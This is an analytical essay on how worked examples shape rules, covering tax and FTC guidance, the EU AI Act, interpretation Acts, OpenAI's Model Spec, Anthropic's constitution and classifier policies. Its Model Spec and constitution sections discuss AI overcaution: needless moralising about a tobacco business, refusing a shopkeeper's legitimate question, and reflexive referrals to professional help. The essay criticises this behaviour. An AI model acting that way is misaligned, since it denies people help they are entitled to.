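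The second Restatement, published in 1981, has a new illustration in which B promises a pension of $200 a month to A, who has worked for him for 40 years. The facts evidently come from the Feinberg case, which an earlier illustration had helped to decide. The new illustration drops the earlier one's disqualification condition, and A simply retires and "forbears to work elsewhere for several years".

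### Treasury regulations

The US Treasury Department writes regulations under powers Congress has given it in the tax statutes. It normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and then adopts a final text, which binds taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service as long as it is consistent with the statute. The examples are part of that text and go through the same procedure as the rules.

The regulation on education expenses lets a taxpayer deduct the cost of education that maintains or improves the skills his work requires, or that his employer demands. He may not deduct the cost of education that qualifies him for a new trade or business. In its first example, A practises a profession other than law, such as engineering, and takes a law degree at night. He cannot deduct the cost because "this course of study qualifies him for a new trade or business".

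In the next example, A is an employee whose employer requires him to take the degree, and he intends to stay in his old profession. Unlike a contrast pair, the two examples differ in two facts but have the same outcome, which shows that neither fact matters. Without the second example, an engineer whose employer had ordered him to study law could reasonably have argued for a deduction, since the regulation allows deductions for education that an employer requires.

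Until a court rejects it, the example has the same legal force as the rest of the regulation, so an engineer in that position today could hardly argue that it was only the Treasury's opinion. He would have to persuade a court that the regulation conflicts with the statute, as a taxpayer did with a different example in *Walton v. Commissioner* (2000). His chances have probably improved since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

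### The Endorsement Guides

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, publishes its Endorsement Guides in Part 255 of Title 16 of the same official code as the Treasury regulations. Like those regulations, the Guides set out general principles followed by numbered examples. But the FTC describes the Guides as its interpretation of the law and as a basis for voluntary compliance. The binding text is a statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

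Under FTC guidance, an endorser should disclose a connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that would affect how much it trusts the endorsement. In one example, a famous tennis player tells a television host that her game has improved since she had laser eye surgery, and she names the clinic. The clinic pays her under a contract to talk about the surgery in public, so she should disclose the arrangement. She is also wearing clothes from a sportswear company that pays her, but she does not mention them. The FTC requires no disclosure about the clothes because "no representation is being made about the clothes in this context".

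Both companies have paid her, but the outcomes differ because she recommended the clinic and said nothing about the clothes. Someone who took the example to be about paid celebrities on television would get the clothing case wrong.

If the FTC sued a player who did the same thing, it would have to prove that she or the clinic had deceived viewers, not just that her conduct matched the example. She could argue that everyone already knew about the contract. The engineer could not make a similar argument under the tax regulation. This difference between the two kinds of example matters in practice only when someone is willing to go to court.

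### High-risk and not high-risk under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, and do not qualify for an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Many businesses will find it hard to tell whether they are covered. Article 6(5) therefore requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of practical examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. Legislatures more often let the agency decide whether to write examples.

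The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). It published a draft on 19 May. The page introducing the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. In mid-November lawyers were still describing the text as a draft. The Commission has some time to finalise it before the high-risk rules apply, which will be from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a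 briefing updated in October 2026.

Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), which explains the draft to employers, lists CV-screening and candidate-ranking software as typical high-risk uses. Under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on how much it actually influences the employment decision, so it can still be high-risk when a human formally makes the final choice. For example, if a program ranks 200 applicants and a manager interviews only the top ten, the program has in effect rejected the other 190, even though the manager chooses whom to hire.

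The Act's preamble describes a use that is not high-risk, in which software checks a teacher's finished marks against that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. Marking students is a sensitive use, as recruitment is, but the teacher has already made the assessment, and the software is not meant to replace or change it without proper human review. If the school let the software adjust marks by itself, the example would no longer apply.

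The Commission has already finished guidelines on Article 50 of the Act, which requires people to disclose certain AI-generated content. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November 2026, more than three months after the duties began to apply. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) highlights an advertising example in which a company that merely commissions an agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a "deployer" with duties of its own. The law firm infers that a brand that chooses the tools or directs their use probably is a deployer.

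### Why people follow examples that do not bind them

A company that has to decide whether its product is high-risk cannot wait for a court ruling. It can consult the general provision and may also find an example that resembles its product, written by officials whose views carry weight with the regulators. Lawyers were already using the examples to advise clients at the draft stage. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* calls them a useful early indication of how the Commission will approach supervision. EU AI Regulation Decoded expects them to shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027.

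Readers can easily mistake such an indication for a promise. In September 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on how dominant companies may treat their competitors. They give a figure rather than a worked example, but the effect is similar. A market share below 40% is a "soft" indication that a company is not dominant. Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines* warns that this is not a safe harbour, since other facts can still establish dominance, but a few sentences later it welcomes "this reintroduction of the safe harbor". If specialists can make this slip within a paragraph, a busy manager will probably remember only that a share below 40% is safe.

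The evidence on how guidance works in practice is better for the United States. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in agencies, industry and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that companies tend to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval or deal with its inspectors constantly, even if they believe the law would let them do something else. Officials usually found it easier to insist on the published position than to make exceptions, because letting one company depart from the guidance looked unfair to its competitors and encouraged others to ask, and each request took time to consider. The study covered guidance in general, so it does not show how much of this effect comes from examples. But examples seem more likely than vague principles to have this effect, since anyone can see when an official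 has treated an identical case differently.

European law adds a legal reason for officials to be consistent. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that an institution which publishes rules for its own conduct limits its discretion, and may breach the principle of equal treatment if it departs from them without good reason. This mainly protects companies against the Commission. In *Expedia* (2012), the same court held that a Commission notice on minor competition cases did not bind national authorities. National authorities will handle most enforcement of the high-risk rules, so a company that relies on an example may find that its national regulator never agreed to it.

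Many lawyers object that an agency makes law without following the required procedure when it writes non-binding examples and then expects everyone to follow them. US agencies must usually invite and answer public comments before they adopt a binding rule, but not before they publish an interpretation. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court described how agencies add layers of guidance to a loosely worded regulation until "law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation". The court set aside the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on how often factories had to monitor their emissions, but only after finding that the agency was treating it as binding in practice.

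The objection is weaker for the examples here than for an internal memorandum. The FTC asked for comments before it last revised the Endorsement Guides, and the European Commission consulted on its draft. The EU's legislature had also ordered the Commission to write the high-risk examples, although it did not make them binding. Parrillo found little sign that officials were using guidance to evade the full procedure. Most of their rigidity came from ordinary pressures to be fair and to get through their work. If agencies had to use that procedure for every example, they would probably publish fewer of them. Companies would then face officials with the same opinions but know less about what those opinions were.

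Consultation does not give anyone a way to remove a bad example afterwards, though, so the objection seems right on this point. An example in a Treasury regulation has legal force, so a taxpayer can ask a court to strike it down. An example that only states an agency's view is harder to challenge. A court may decide there is nothing to review until the agency acts on the example, and the agency has no reason to act against companies that have already changed their products to comply.

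## Worked cases in AI specifications

OpenAI can change an example in the Model Spec at any time, and it has published at least seven versions of the document since May 2024. A bad example could disappear within months, whereas the Goa illustration stayed in the Indian Penal Code for six decades after it stopped fitting its section. According to OpenAI, anyone in the company may propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send comments or publish criticism, but they can't make OpenAI act on it, and no court can strike out an example.

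### The parts of a pair

An example in the Model Spec usually begins with a short prompt from a user, sometimes preceded by instructions from a developer, meaning a business or programmer who has built a product on OpenAI's models. Two answers follow, one headed "Compliant" and the other headed "Violation", with a few words naming the fault. The answers may break off after a sentence or two, because OpenAI wants to make one distinction clear rather than simulate a full conversation.

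Writing a compliant answer for an AI specification is more demanding than writing an illustration for a penal code. Macaulay had to describe what A did and state whether it was theft, but not show the best way to borrow a book from a friend's library. The drafter of a compliant answer has to write out the conduct itself, including its tone and length, and a reader may take any detail of it as guidance.

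Each pair also has a rank, set by the section around it. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level instruction. The system level, which OpenAI controls, is below root, followed by the developer and user levels. Guidelines are at the bottom, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

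A section's authority level appears beside its heading, so an example copied out of the section loses that information. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 update added a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world, with examples about loneliness, relationship advice and emotional closeness to the model. Users can't waive the principle behind those examples. A sample answer illustrating a guideline on tone may look just as firm, but a user can set that guideline aside without mentioning it.

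A principle's rank can also change while its wording stays the same. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, a change Mowshowitz regretted. Any example that stayed in that section now illustrates a default that a user can explicitly override.

### A tobacco company and a shopkeeper

In one of the easier examples, from a section called "Assume best intentions", a user asks for help with a business plan for a new tobacco company. The compliant answer mentions the industry's heavy regulation and competitive market and then starts on the plan. The violating answer also offers to help but begins with ethical questions for the user to consider. The label gives the fault as "Emphasizes needing to ethically justify starting a tobacco company".

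Selling tobacco is legal in most places and the user shows no sign of planning anything else, so most readers would have expected the model to help. The useful part of the example is the wrong answer, which breaks the principle through its emphasis rather than by refusing. Without the label, a reader comparing the two openings could conclude that the mistake was asking questions, or mentioning ethics at all.

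Even with the label, some doubt remains about what a good plan may contain. A paragraph on the laws against selling to minors clearly belongs, but one on the public's dislike of tobacco companies could be sound advice about risk or a disguised reproach, depending on how the model writes it. The lesson also has to extend beyond tobacco, because a model that learned to hold back its opinions only about cigarettes might still lecture someone who wants to open a casino.

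The first Model Spec, of May 2024, had a harder example under a rule that the assistant should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. One user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the right answer is a brief refusal. Another user, a small shop owner worried about theft, asks which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. The right answer to the shop owner lists the methods, and a refusal is wrong.

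The assistant should give the shopkeeper almost the same list that it would be wrong to give the first user. The word "facilitate" does not distinguish the two cases, since a thief could use the list no matter who asked for it. OpenAI acknowledged this in a note beside the example, but reasoned that most knowledge can be used for both good and bad purposes and that helping the shopkeeper was still the best choice.

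The two prompts are an imperfect contrast pair because they differ in two facts. The second user has a legitimate purpose, and she asks what to watch for, which is slightly different from asking how to escape. If the purpose counts, a thief only has to claim to own a shop, and the model can't check. If the kind of information counts, owning a shop hardly matters. A third prompt, from someone who asks how shoplifters usually operate and gives no reason, would fall between the two examples and would have shown which fact OpenAI cared about.

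### How the examples have changed

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first version as a draft that drew on the company's existing documentation and its research on model behaviour. OpenAI (2024) also explained how it would print sample messages, since conversations inside the model contain special codes that most people would not understand. In that version, ticks and crosses marked the good and bad answers, and any explanation was in the surrounding notes. The current label puts a reason next to the bad answer, which makes it harder to copy the outcome without understanding the reason for it.

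In February 2025 OpenAI put the text of its Model Spec in the public domain. It announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that anyone could reuse the source files and a set of test prompts. Since then the company has had worked cases in both the document and the tests, and it relies on the tests for less common situations.

Later updates added examples mostly where the wording of an answer matters as much as its content. In September 2025 OpenAI expanded the examples of the model's default personality. The next month it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, with examples in which the model acknowledges a person's feelings without reinforcing a false belief. Such a reply is hard to word, so a sample answer helps even a reader who accepts the principle.

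OpenAI also removes guidance that its models no longer need. Earlier versions of its specification advised models to show their work before answering problems that needed calculation. By March 2026 the company found that its newer models had learned to do this during training, and in August it deleted guidance written for models that could not yet reason through a problem before replying. Macaulay's successors could not do the same, because the readers of a penal code do not all become better at reading it at the same time.

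The revision of 29 October 2026 explained its principles more fully. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge situations their instructions do not address. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the accompanying release note, which also mentions changes to some default behaviour.

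The new text has some worked cases in running prose. In one that Mowshowitz quotes, a user wants to send an angry email they may later regret. The model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. This is a boundary case because staying silent and refusing to send the email would both fail the user. The passage includes the reason, which many pairs do not, but it has no violating answer, so a reader has to guess where helping someone reflect turns into nagging. One warning seems fine, but a second, after the user has read the first and asked again, probably is not.

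### What effect an example has on its principle

OpenAI's March 2026 post uses the term "interpretive aids" for examples and for lists of considerations that a model should weigh. The list for side effects, for instance, includes avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal. Both are meant to help models and people apply the principles consistently in grey areas.

The post does not explain what a model should do if an example and its principle conflict, or whether the facts of an example limit the principle, although an aid to interpretation sounds subordinate to the text it helps to interpret. The overview and definitions of the October 2025 version, where a lawyer would look for an interpretation clause, do not answer these questions either. They explain in detail how instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rank against one another, but not how an example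 ranks against the principle it illustrates.

OpenAI describes the document's overview as mainly for human readers and the rest as direct instructions to the model, except for commentary in separate blocks. On a strict reading, an example outside those blocks is an instruction with the full authority of its section. This reading is close to the Madhya Pradesh High Court's view of Indian illustrations, and it does not fit well with calling the examples aids. It also complicates OpenAI's statement that the document's primary audience is human, since most of its sentences address the model.

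OpenAI wants examples that take a clear stance on hard conflicts, and such examples can also add to the principles they illustrate. If an example shows the model telling a nervous writer that her story is dull, and the principles on honesty and warmth do not already determine how blunt to be, the example settles that question. Macaulay's claim that illustrations never add to the law faces the same difficulty.

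In the October 2025 overview, OpenAI also describes its specific default instructions as "a template for handling conflicts" between goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. By calling them a template, OpenAI seems to invite a model to apply a specific answer to other cases. But the sentence is about default instructions in general, and OpenAI does not say how far the model should extend them.

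The October 2026 text may come closest to an interpretation clause. After the passage about the angry email, OpenAI adds that the same approach applies to its own instructions, including those in the Model Spec. A model should ask what OpenAI meant by a principle and not apply it only literally. OpenAI does not explicitly extend this approach to the examples, though it would be odd to read them word for word when the principles are not read that way.

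### Model Spec Evals

The tests that accompany the Model Spec contain far more decided cases than a reader would want in the document. Guo and Wolfe divided the policy sections into 225 focus areas, each a substantive clause, and wrote 596 prompts to test them, an average of fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 and other models helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher checked whether each prompt was realistic and tested its clause.

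A grader with the whole Model Spec but no rubric has to find the relevant clause among hundreds and then decide how it applies. This can go wrong, as with the prompt that calls for a single haiku. A grader could reasonably conclude that three haiku would satisfy a romantic customer and that the developer would surely not mind. The rubric rules this out in one sentence. It identifies only the point that determines compliance and leaves out other requirements of a good answer, such as the quality of the haiku.

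A wrong rubric will mislead the grader, so the researchers also tested the rubrics. For each prompt, they wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts the rubric produced. When the two disagreed, a person checked whether the error was in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label.

The need for rubrics is evidence about the specification, because the grader was one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time and had the full text, including the examples. Guo and Wolfe also see the rubrics as a way to learn where models, without help, interpret the Model Spec as OpenAI intended. This would involve comparing a model's reading of a case with the rubric, which they leave for later work.

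The share of compliant answers gives each model's score:

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking scored highest in almost every section of the document and GPT-4o lowest. The gap between them was at least ten percentage points in nearly all sections and almost thirty in the one on doing the best work. With 596 prompts, chance alone gives each overall score a standard error of one to two points, so the difference between 87% and 89% means very little. The improvement since GPT-4o is much too large to be chance, but some of it comes from testing an old model against policies OpenAI wrote after training it.

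GPT-5, the highest scorer, was also the grader and had helped to write the prompts and rubrics. A model may favour answers that resemble its own. The rubrics leave less room for this bias than a general instruction to judge compliance would, and the human checks should have caught the worst errors, but a second grader from another company would make the top rankings easier to trust.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests do not weight prompts by importance or by how often similar requests occur in real use. A failure on a prompt about a haiku counts as much as a failure on a prompt from a suicidal user. The published prompts are text only, so they leave out images and tasks in which a model uses other software. They also focus on simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. OpenAI measures some of these other behaviours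 internally, but the published results give the public only a rough picture of ordinary behaviour and little evidence of how a model responds when people try to manipulate it.

### Reasons instead of pairs

Anthropic's constitution for Claude consists mostly of explanations, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says it prefers to cultivate judgment and to give reasons for the rules it does impose. The worked cases appear within the explanations rather than as a regular series of compliant and violating answers.

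In one of Anthropic's worked cases, an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather, even if someone asks. Anthropic points out that a new employee given the same order would probably guess that it is meant to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about flight delays, and would politely decline to discuss the weather. Out of context, the order could look like an attempt to hide important information. The case includes the reasoning that connects the facts to the outcome, so readers are unlikely to think the rule applies only to airlines.

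The constitution also has a method for the shopkeeper problem. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, perhaps a thousand people, and to choose the best response to all of them. Most people who ask how shoplifters operate are probably curious or worried about theft, and a general answer would help a thief very little. But Claude should refuse a request that could contribute to mass deaths even if only one sender in a million is dangerous. The method covers users who give no reason, a case the first Model Spec's two examples left out. It depends, however, on Claude's guess about who is asking, and two careful readers could guess differently.

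Anthropic's main argument against narrow rules is that a model may learn broader, unintended lessons from them. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good, this may teach the model that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. It may then behave that way in other situations. An example that shows no reason for its outcome could have the same effect. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give this argument some support, since transcripts that explained the assistant's values improved its behaviour more than transcripts that only showed it behaving well.

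OpenAI answers that even a clever model can't calculate the right trade-off between helpfulness and caution, because people want different things. If the published rule were only to be helpful and safe, OpenAI argues, nobody outside the company could debate which requests a model should refuse. A specific example gives critics something definite to object to. This seems right, and it is a good reason to publish examples even if a model could learn the same behaviour from reasons alone.

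Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account the text, Anthropic's explanations and its views about particular cases. Cases therefore count, along with explanations, as evidence of what the text means. The clause does not specify which prevails when cases and explanations conflict, but it gives a model more guidance on interpretation than anything in the overview of the October 2025 Model Spec.

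Observers disagree about whether the two documents are growing more alike. CNA reported that OpenAI's October 2026 revision echoed Anthropic's approach, while Mowshowitz thought the contrast had, if anything, widened. They are probably looking at different parts of the revision. OpenAI now groups its principles under values and explains them more fully, as Anthropic does. But the principles are still mainly rules about how to act, and Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had removed the sections most like a description of character, which asked the model to love humanity and be curious.

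### Policies for classifiers

Some specifications govern a program that only sorts content. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. They are meant for websites and other services that moderate what their users post. A service writes its own policy and gives it to the model along with each item to check. The model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The service can change the policy without retraining the model.

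OpenAI's guide for people writing such policies recommends including definitions, criteria and short borderline examples, some that violate the policy and some that don't. These examples are simpler than the Model Spec's pairs because each is a piece of content with a label, without an ideal answer to imitate.

A forum's spam policy might include an example of an allowed message, in which a member mentions her pottery shop once in a discussion about glazes. A second example might show the same message posted in forty unrelated discussions and labelled as spam. Together, the examples show that repetition makes the message spam and that selling is allowed. A classifier trained on them could still treat pottery as relevant, but the forum can easily check this by changing the product and seeing whether the verdict changes. It is much harder to check whether a model has picked up the wrong tone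 from an example of a compliant answer.

The older way to build a classifier is to train it only on labelled examples, with no written policy. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy. But if a forum uses a classifier trained only on examples, a member whose post is removed can't read the standard used to judge it, and the forum can't change that standard by editing a sentence.

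### Repositories of decided cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving decided cases a much larger role in aligning AI models while keeping the cases readable. The proposal was meant to complement a written constitution. OpenAI funded the project through a programme on democratic input to AI.

The process starts with seed cases, which are questions that someone might put to an AI system in a particular field. Experts in that field then discuss what would make one answer appropriate and another not, and the researchers extract the relevant dimensions from their discussions. A language model varies the seed cases along those dimensions to produce situations that nobody has yet reported. Finally, members of the public judge the cases and suggest improvements.

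The team tried the expert stage with 20 legal specialists, who considered what a chatbot should do when people ask it for legal advice. Their concerns fell into four groups, covering the user, the query, the AI system's abilities and the effects on society. They generally wanted the chatbot to help people find the right questions and the relevant information rather than give a definite legal opinion. They also raised points that a general principle of helpfulness would be unlikely to suggest, such as whether a conversation with a chatbot would be confidential.

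The dimensions help a model identify which features of a case matter. With only a collection of cases, it would be in the position of Hart's boy in church, who had to work out which features of his father's conduct mattered. If the experts have identified the user's jurisdiction as important and her reason for asking as less so, the model has some basis for deciding which earlier case a new one resembles. It still has to weigh the dimensions when they point to different precedents, and the repository may not contain a case that settles the conflict.

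Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a procedure in which people or a model look up earlier decisions before judging a new case. Both the people and the model came closer to the community's own judgments this way than when they worked from rules. This suggests that precedents can convey things that rules leave out, at least for contested ideas on which a community has already expressed its view. It does not show that a repository of precedents would work for questions on which the public is deeply divided, where someone still has to choose whose judgment becomes the precedent.

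A large repository of cases would also bring back something like the volumes of law reports that Macaulay hoped his illustrations would replace. A model can search thousands of cases in a moment, but a person who wants to know how the model will treat her can't, and her search may turn up two cases like hers with opposite outcomes.

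## Whether an example limits or extends its rule

OpenAI calls the Model Spec's examples interpretive aids, but the term leaves open whether an example can limit or extend its principle. The Indian courts held that an illustration does neither. Some legislatures elsewhere have answered the question by statute, and several of them allow an example to extend a rule.

### Inside the rule, outside it, or in doubt

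An example's effect on its rule depends on whether the rule's text covers the example's facts and on the outcome the drafter gives those facts. The table shows four possibilities for the invented rule "Do not disclose a private person's personal information." The first is the original example, in which a model refuses to give a user a neighbour's home address, and the other three are new.

| Position of the facts | Example | Effect on what the rule covers |
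|---|---|---|
| Clearly inside the rule text, and the rule applies | The model refuses to give a neighbour's home address | None |
| In the doubtful area | The model refuses to tell a user when the neighbour leaves for work | Settles the doubt, here by widening the rule slightly |
| Clearly outside the rule text, but the rule applies | The model refuses to give the address of a dental practice | Widens the rule, if readers follow the example |
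| Clearly inside the rule text, but the rule does not apply | The model gives the neighbour's home address to a user who has found his dog | Narrows the rule, if readers follow the example |

The original example doesn't change the rule. A neighbour is a private person and a home address is personal information, so the model would have had to refuse even without the example.

It is less clear whether a person's daily routine is personal information. Macaulay would probably have argued that the rule always covered the neighbour's departure time and that the example only showed this. But before reading the example, someone could reasonably have thought that "personal information" meant the kind of thing found in a record, such as an address or a date of birth, and the example rules that reading out.

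The dental practice is harder to fit under the rule, because the words "private person" seem to exclude it. A reader who accepts the example still has to work out whether it covers all businesses, only those with patients to protect, or only requests for an address. The lost dog example creates an exception with equally uncertain limits. It might also help a user who has found the neighbour's wallet, but probably not an old friend who wants to send the neighbour a birthday card. A drafter who wanted an exception for returning lost property could have written one in general words, which would have given readers some idea of its limits.

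### How an ordinary example narrows a rule

An example that doesn't change what a rule says can still narrow it in practice, because people usually assume the writer chose the example for a reason. If a host tells a guest to take anything from the fridge, "the yoghurt, for instance", the guest may hesitate to take the champagne.

A careful reader of the address example might ask why the drafter chose a neighbour, and plausibly answer that a neighbour lives close enough for the user to walk over and cause trouble. The rule would then matter less for someone who lives 500 miles away, and hardly at all for someone abroad. The reader is assuming that the drafter chose each fact deliberately, but the drafter may have used the first case that came to mind. The Lahore High Court's reading of section 106 similarly narrowed the rule, confining it to cases like its two illustrations.

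An extreme example can mislead in a similar way. If the only example under a rule against harassment is a man who sends a woman 200 messages in a day, some readers will conclude that 20 are acceptable. Nothing in the rule supports this, but they may think the example shows how bad conduct has to be to break the rule.

### What legislatures have written

Many countries have an interpretation Act, a statute about how to read other statutes. Ross Carter, a New Zealand legislative drafter, traces the history of these Acts in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2020). Upper Canada had one in 1837 and the United Kingdom in 1850. An Irish bill of 1891, which never became law, would have made "cat" include "kitten". Carter describes the rules in these Acts as defaults that apply unless a particular statute provides otherwise.

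Clauses about examples came later. Under one in the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974, the worked examples in the second schedule are not exhaustive, and the rest of the Act prevails if there is a conflict. Singapore adopted the same two rules for all its Acts from 1 November 2000, according to vLex (2000). Section 7A of its *Interpretation Act* explicitly covers illustrations as well as examples, which suits a country whose penal code descends from Macaulay's.

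In Ireland, by contrast, section 11 of the Interpretation Act 2005 provides that an example is not exhaustive and "may extend, but does not limit, the meaning of the provision". The section has no rule for conflicts between an example and its provision. It covers only examples under the heading "Example" or its Irish equivalent, at the end of a provision or in a related schedule. A clause with the same condition in an AI specification would cover the Model Spec's labelled pairs but not cases described in running prose, such as the one about the angry email.

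Under an earlier version of section 15AD of Australia's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, examples were not exhaustive, and the provision prevailed over an inconsistent example (Federal Register of Legislation, 2009). A later version omits the rule on conflict and provides that an example "may extend the operation of the provision" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

New Zealand's current clause, section 23 of NZLII's *Legislation Act 2019* (2019), is the shortest, providing only that an example "does not limit the provision". But section 10 makes examples part of the text from which readers must work out the meaning of the law. The Act replaced New Zealand Legislation's *Interpretation Act 1999* (2021), which listed examples among the matters that a reader "may" consider. New Zealand judges must therefore now consider examples, although neither section 10 nor section 23 settles whether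 an example can extend the provision.

Section 14D of Queensland's *Acts Interpretation Act 1954* (Queensland Legislation, 2024) is the most complete. It combines the Irish rules with an instruction for apparent conflicts. Readers must first interpret the example and the provision in the context of each other and the rest of the Act. If the two are still inconsistent, the provision prevails.

| Clause | Does an example limit the provision? | Can it extend the provision? | Which prevails in a conflict? |
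|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, section 7A | "not to be taken as exhaustive" | Not stated | The provision |
| Ireland, section 11 | Not exhaustive; "does not limit" | Yes | Not stated |
| Australia, section 15AD (2009) | "shall not be taken to be exhaustive" | Not stated | The provision |
| Australia, section 15AD (2024) | "not exhaustive" | Yes | Not stated |
| New Zealand, section 23 | "does not limit" | Not stated | Not stated |
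| Queensland, section 14D | "not exhaustive"; "does not limit" | Yes | The provision |

"Not exhaustive" and "does not limit" can lead to different outcomes. Under either phrase, someone who argues that only neighbours' addresses count loses. But suppose a user relies on the example of the lost dog to get an address. He can agree that the examples are not exhaustive and still insist that this one exempts him. Under the Irish or New Zealand wording he should lose, because an example that exempted a case clearly inside the rule would limit the rule. He should also lose in Singapore, where the provision prevails over a conflicting example, but he has an argument under Australia's current wording.

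### When an extension becomes a contradiction

One of the Queensland Act's own examples settles a doubt about a rule without contradicting the rule. Under section 15DA, a law whose start has been postponed begins automatically on the day after one year from the date of assent, unless a regulation allows more time. The subsection alone leaves some doubt about whether that year includes the day of assent. In the example, an Act receives assent on 5 April 1995 and begins automatically on 6 April 1996. The day of assent therefore does not count, since otherwise the Act would have begun a day earlier.

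The dental practice would be a harder test of the Queensland clause. A supporter of the example could argue that the privacy rule neither permits nor forbids disclosing a business address, so the example adds a case without contradicting the rule. An opponent would reply that the drafter wrote "private person" to leave businesses out. Both arguments are reasonable, but the opponent would clearly be right if another rule in the same document required the model to give out business contact details. Without such a rule, the words "may extend" favour the example. A judge in Singapore, who does not have those words to rely on, could more easily disregard it.

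Legislatures have a good reason to let an example extend a rule, because they enacted it along with the rule, and a person who relied on it would have cause to complain if a court ignored it. But if an example extends a tax or a criminal offence, someone who read only the rule text may have thought her conduct was lawful. It is fair to reply that she could have read the example printed underneath, but that reply is weaker when her case merely resembles the one described, because nobody told her which resemblances would count.

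An interpretation clause does not identify those resemblances either, so a judge who knows that an example may extend a provision can still extend it in the wrong direction. If the Irish clause had applied in *Ruttanji Ramji*, the railway contractors could have argued that the illustration of the unpaid debt extended the section to give them interest. The Privy Council would still have had to decide whether the interest was part of the illustration's point or an incidental detail.

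Judges also use examples that no such clause covers. In *Mondelez v AMWU* (2020), the High Court of Australia had to decide what ten days of paid personal leave a year meant for factory workers on 12-hour shifts. They were entitled to 120 hours if a day meant a shift, or 72 if it meant a tenth of their ordinary hours in a fortnight. The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill included examples of how the leave was meant to work. According to *What Parliament Didn't Say* (2025), three of the judges relied on those examples, and the majority chose the reading that gave 72 hours.

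Section 15AD did not apply, because it covers only examples in an Act. The judges could consult the memorandum under section 15AB, which lets them decide how much weight to give such material. If Parliament had put the same examples in the Act, the judges would have had much less freedom to discount them. An example's authority can therefore depend on which document it appears in, even when its facts and outcome are the same.

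### Standard examples in German law

In German criminal law, a *Regelbeispiel*, or standard example, is a listed type of case that normally justifies a heavier sentence. It carries more weight than an illustration but less than a fixed rule. It describes a class of conduct rather than a particular incident, so it is not quite a worked example.

Theft under section 242 of the Criminal Code carries a fine or up to five years in prison. Section 243 raises the range to between three months and ten years for "especially serious" cases. A case is normally especially serious if, for example, the thief breaks into a building, steals something protected by a locked container, makes a business of stealing, or exploits another person's helplessness.

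A judge may decide that a listed theft is not especially serious, or that an unlisted one is. Suppose a man climbs through a shed window, takes a drill worth 90 euros, and returns it the next morning with an apology. His case is on the list, but a judge may decide that the circumstances as a whole do not make it especially serious. If an official uses his own key to enter a public storeroom and steals very valuable jewellery from an open shelf, he has not broken in, and his theft may not match anything else on the list. A judge may still find it as serious as the listed ones.

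Closed lists cause trouble when the world changes. An old Prussian statute imposed a heavier penalty on people who brought a horse-drawn vehicle to steal wood from a forest. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to thieves who had come by motor vehicle. Many German lawyers regard the decision as a forbidden analogy, because a motor vehicle is not horse-drawn. If the statute had used a standard example, the court could have reasoned openly that using a motor vehicle makes the theft at least as serious as using a horse-drawn one. Section 243 itself had a closed list until a reform took effect in 1970.

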